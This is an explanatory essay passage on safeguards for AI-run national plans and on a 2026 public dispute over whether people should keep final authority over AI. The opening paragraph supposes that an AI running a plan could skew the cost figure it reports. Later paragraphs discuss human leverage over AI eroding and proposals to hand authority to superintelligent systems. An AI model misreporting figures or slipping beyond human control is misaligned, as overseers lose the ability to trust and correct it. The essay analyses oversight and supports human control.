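Preset review triggers work like the signposts in London's flood plan. A government whose energy plan relies on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air could promise to reconsider the plan if removal still costs more than $300 a tonne in 2032. Someone other than the AI running the plan should measure the cost, because an AI that scores better when the plan continues could benefit from a low figure.

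Records of the evidence behind each decision help later officials see whether the reasons still apply. A record should include the version of the AI, the data it used, the main assumptions, any objections and what would justify changing the decision. Before Covid-19, British officials who moved jobs took much of their knowledge with them, and a ministry can't query an AI system it has since replaced.

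People's authority to stop an AI is the last defence against locking in a bad decision, but a legal right to switch it off is of little use if hospitals can't function without it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) attributes people's leverage over AI to the AI's dependence on what they supply and the losses they can impose on it if bargaining fails. The paper argues that this leverage eventually becomes too weak as AI becomes more capable, and people then have to rely on the AI's goals matching theirs. Institutions could at least avoid giving up their leverage early by keeping control of the electricity supply and manual backups, and by running essential services without the AI for one week a year.

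Stopping a plan can also be dangerous. If a government cooled the planet for decades by spraying reflective particles and then suddenly stopped, much of the warming the particles had offset would occur within about a decade. The government would need to work out a safe way to wind down the spraying before starting it.

These safeguards affect an emergency response very differently:

| Safeguard | Effect in an emergency |
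|---|---|
| Staged commitments | Slow the response, because officials wait for results between stages |
| Human approval before every step | Slows the response, sometimes fatally |
| Human authority to interrupt | Causes no delay unless someone uses it |
| Expiry dates | Cause no delay at first, but may end the response too soon |
| Preset triggers | Can speed up the response if they start a prepared plan |
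| Records of evidence | Cause little delay if software keeps them automatically |

If infections double every four days, they grow elevenfold during a two-week pilot. A government could avoid such delays by letting AI take easily reversible steps at once, such as disconnecting an infected computer, while requiring a person to approve irreversible ones, such as erasing its data. It would have to sort the steps in advance and could misclassify some, because a step that is easy to reverse on one computer can do permanent harm when applied widely. Disconnecting every hospital in the country for a day, for example, could kill patients.

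### Who has the final say?

In November 2026 a dispute over whether people should keep the final say became public. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, people will die unnecessarily if it is not allowed to decide. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use once evidence shows they are safer than human drivers. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

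Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, objected, writing that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said losing all control over the future in exchange for a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch". Both companies compete with Anthropic, and Mills adds that some AI leaders privately fear that talk of handing over decisions will feed a public backlash. But their objection doesn't depend on their motives, because a society that gives up control may be unable to take it back if the AI turns out to be worse than expected.

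Amodei denied wanting AI to govern and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said Axios had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control" without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report, and Anthropic said it trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. The Straits Times notes that Amodei's reply did not address the earlier remarks. Amodei said it would probably be unsafe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely by itself, but he did not say where the limit should be.

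Five days after the Axios report, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he says that elected governments must shape AI's future and proposes that people be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers would report risks and incidents, and independent experts would check their work. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute believes, but is not certain, that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee them. President Trump, by contrast, had dismissed international guardrails in September, saying that AI needs only a strong and smart president.

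Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is reasonable, but planning for existential threats involves both. The same program could work out each night which hospitals need vaccines, which is completing a task, and decide how many lives today are worth a small reduction in the risk of extinction, which is governing. The comparison with self-driving cars is also weak here, because nobody can collect a similar safety record for decisions about human extinction.

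Supporters of human control also have to explain how it would work in practice. Castro cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, even if no government formally hands over power. An official might have the legal right to refuse any AI decision, but if 1,000 needed approval each day, the official would have less than 30 seconds to judge whether to refuse each one.
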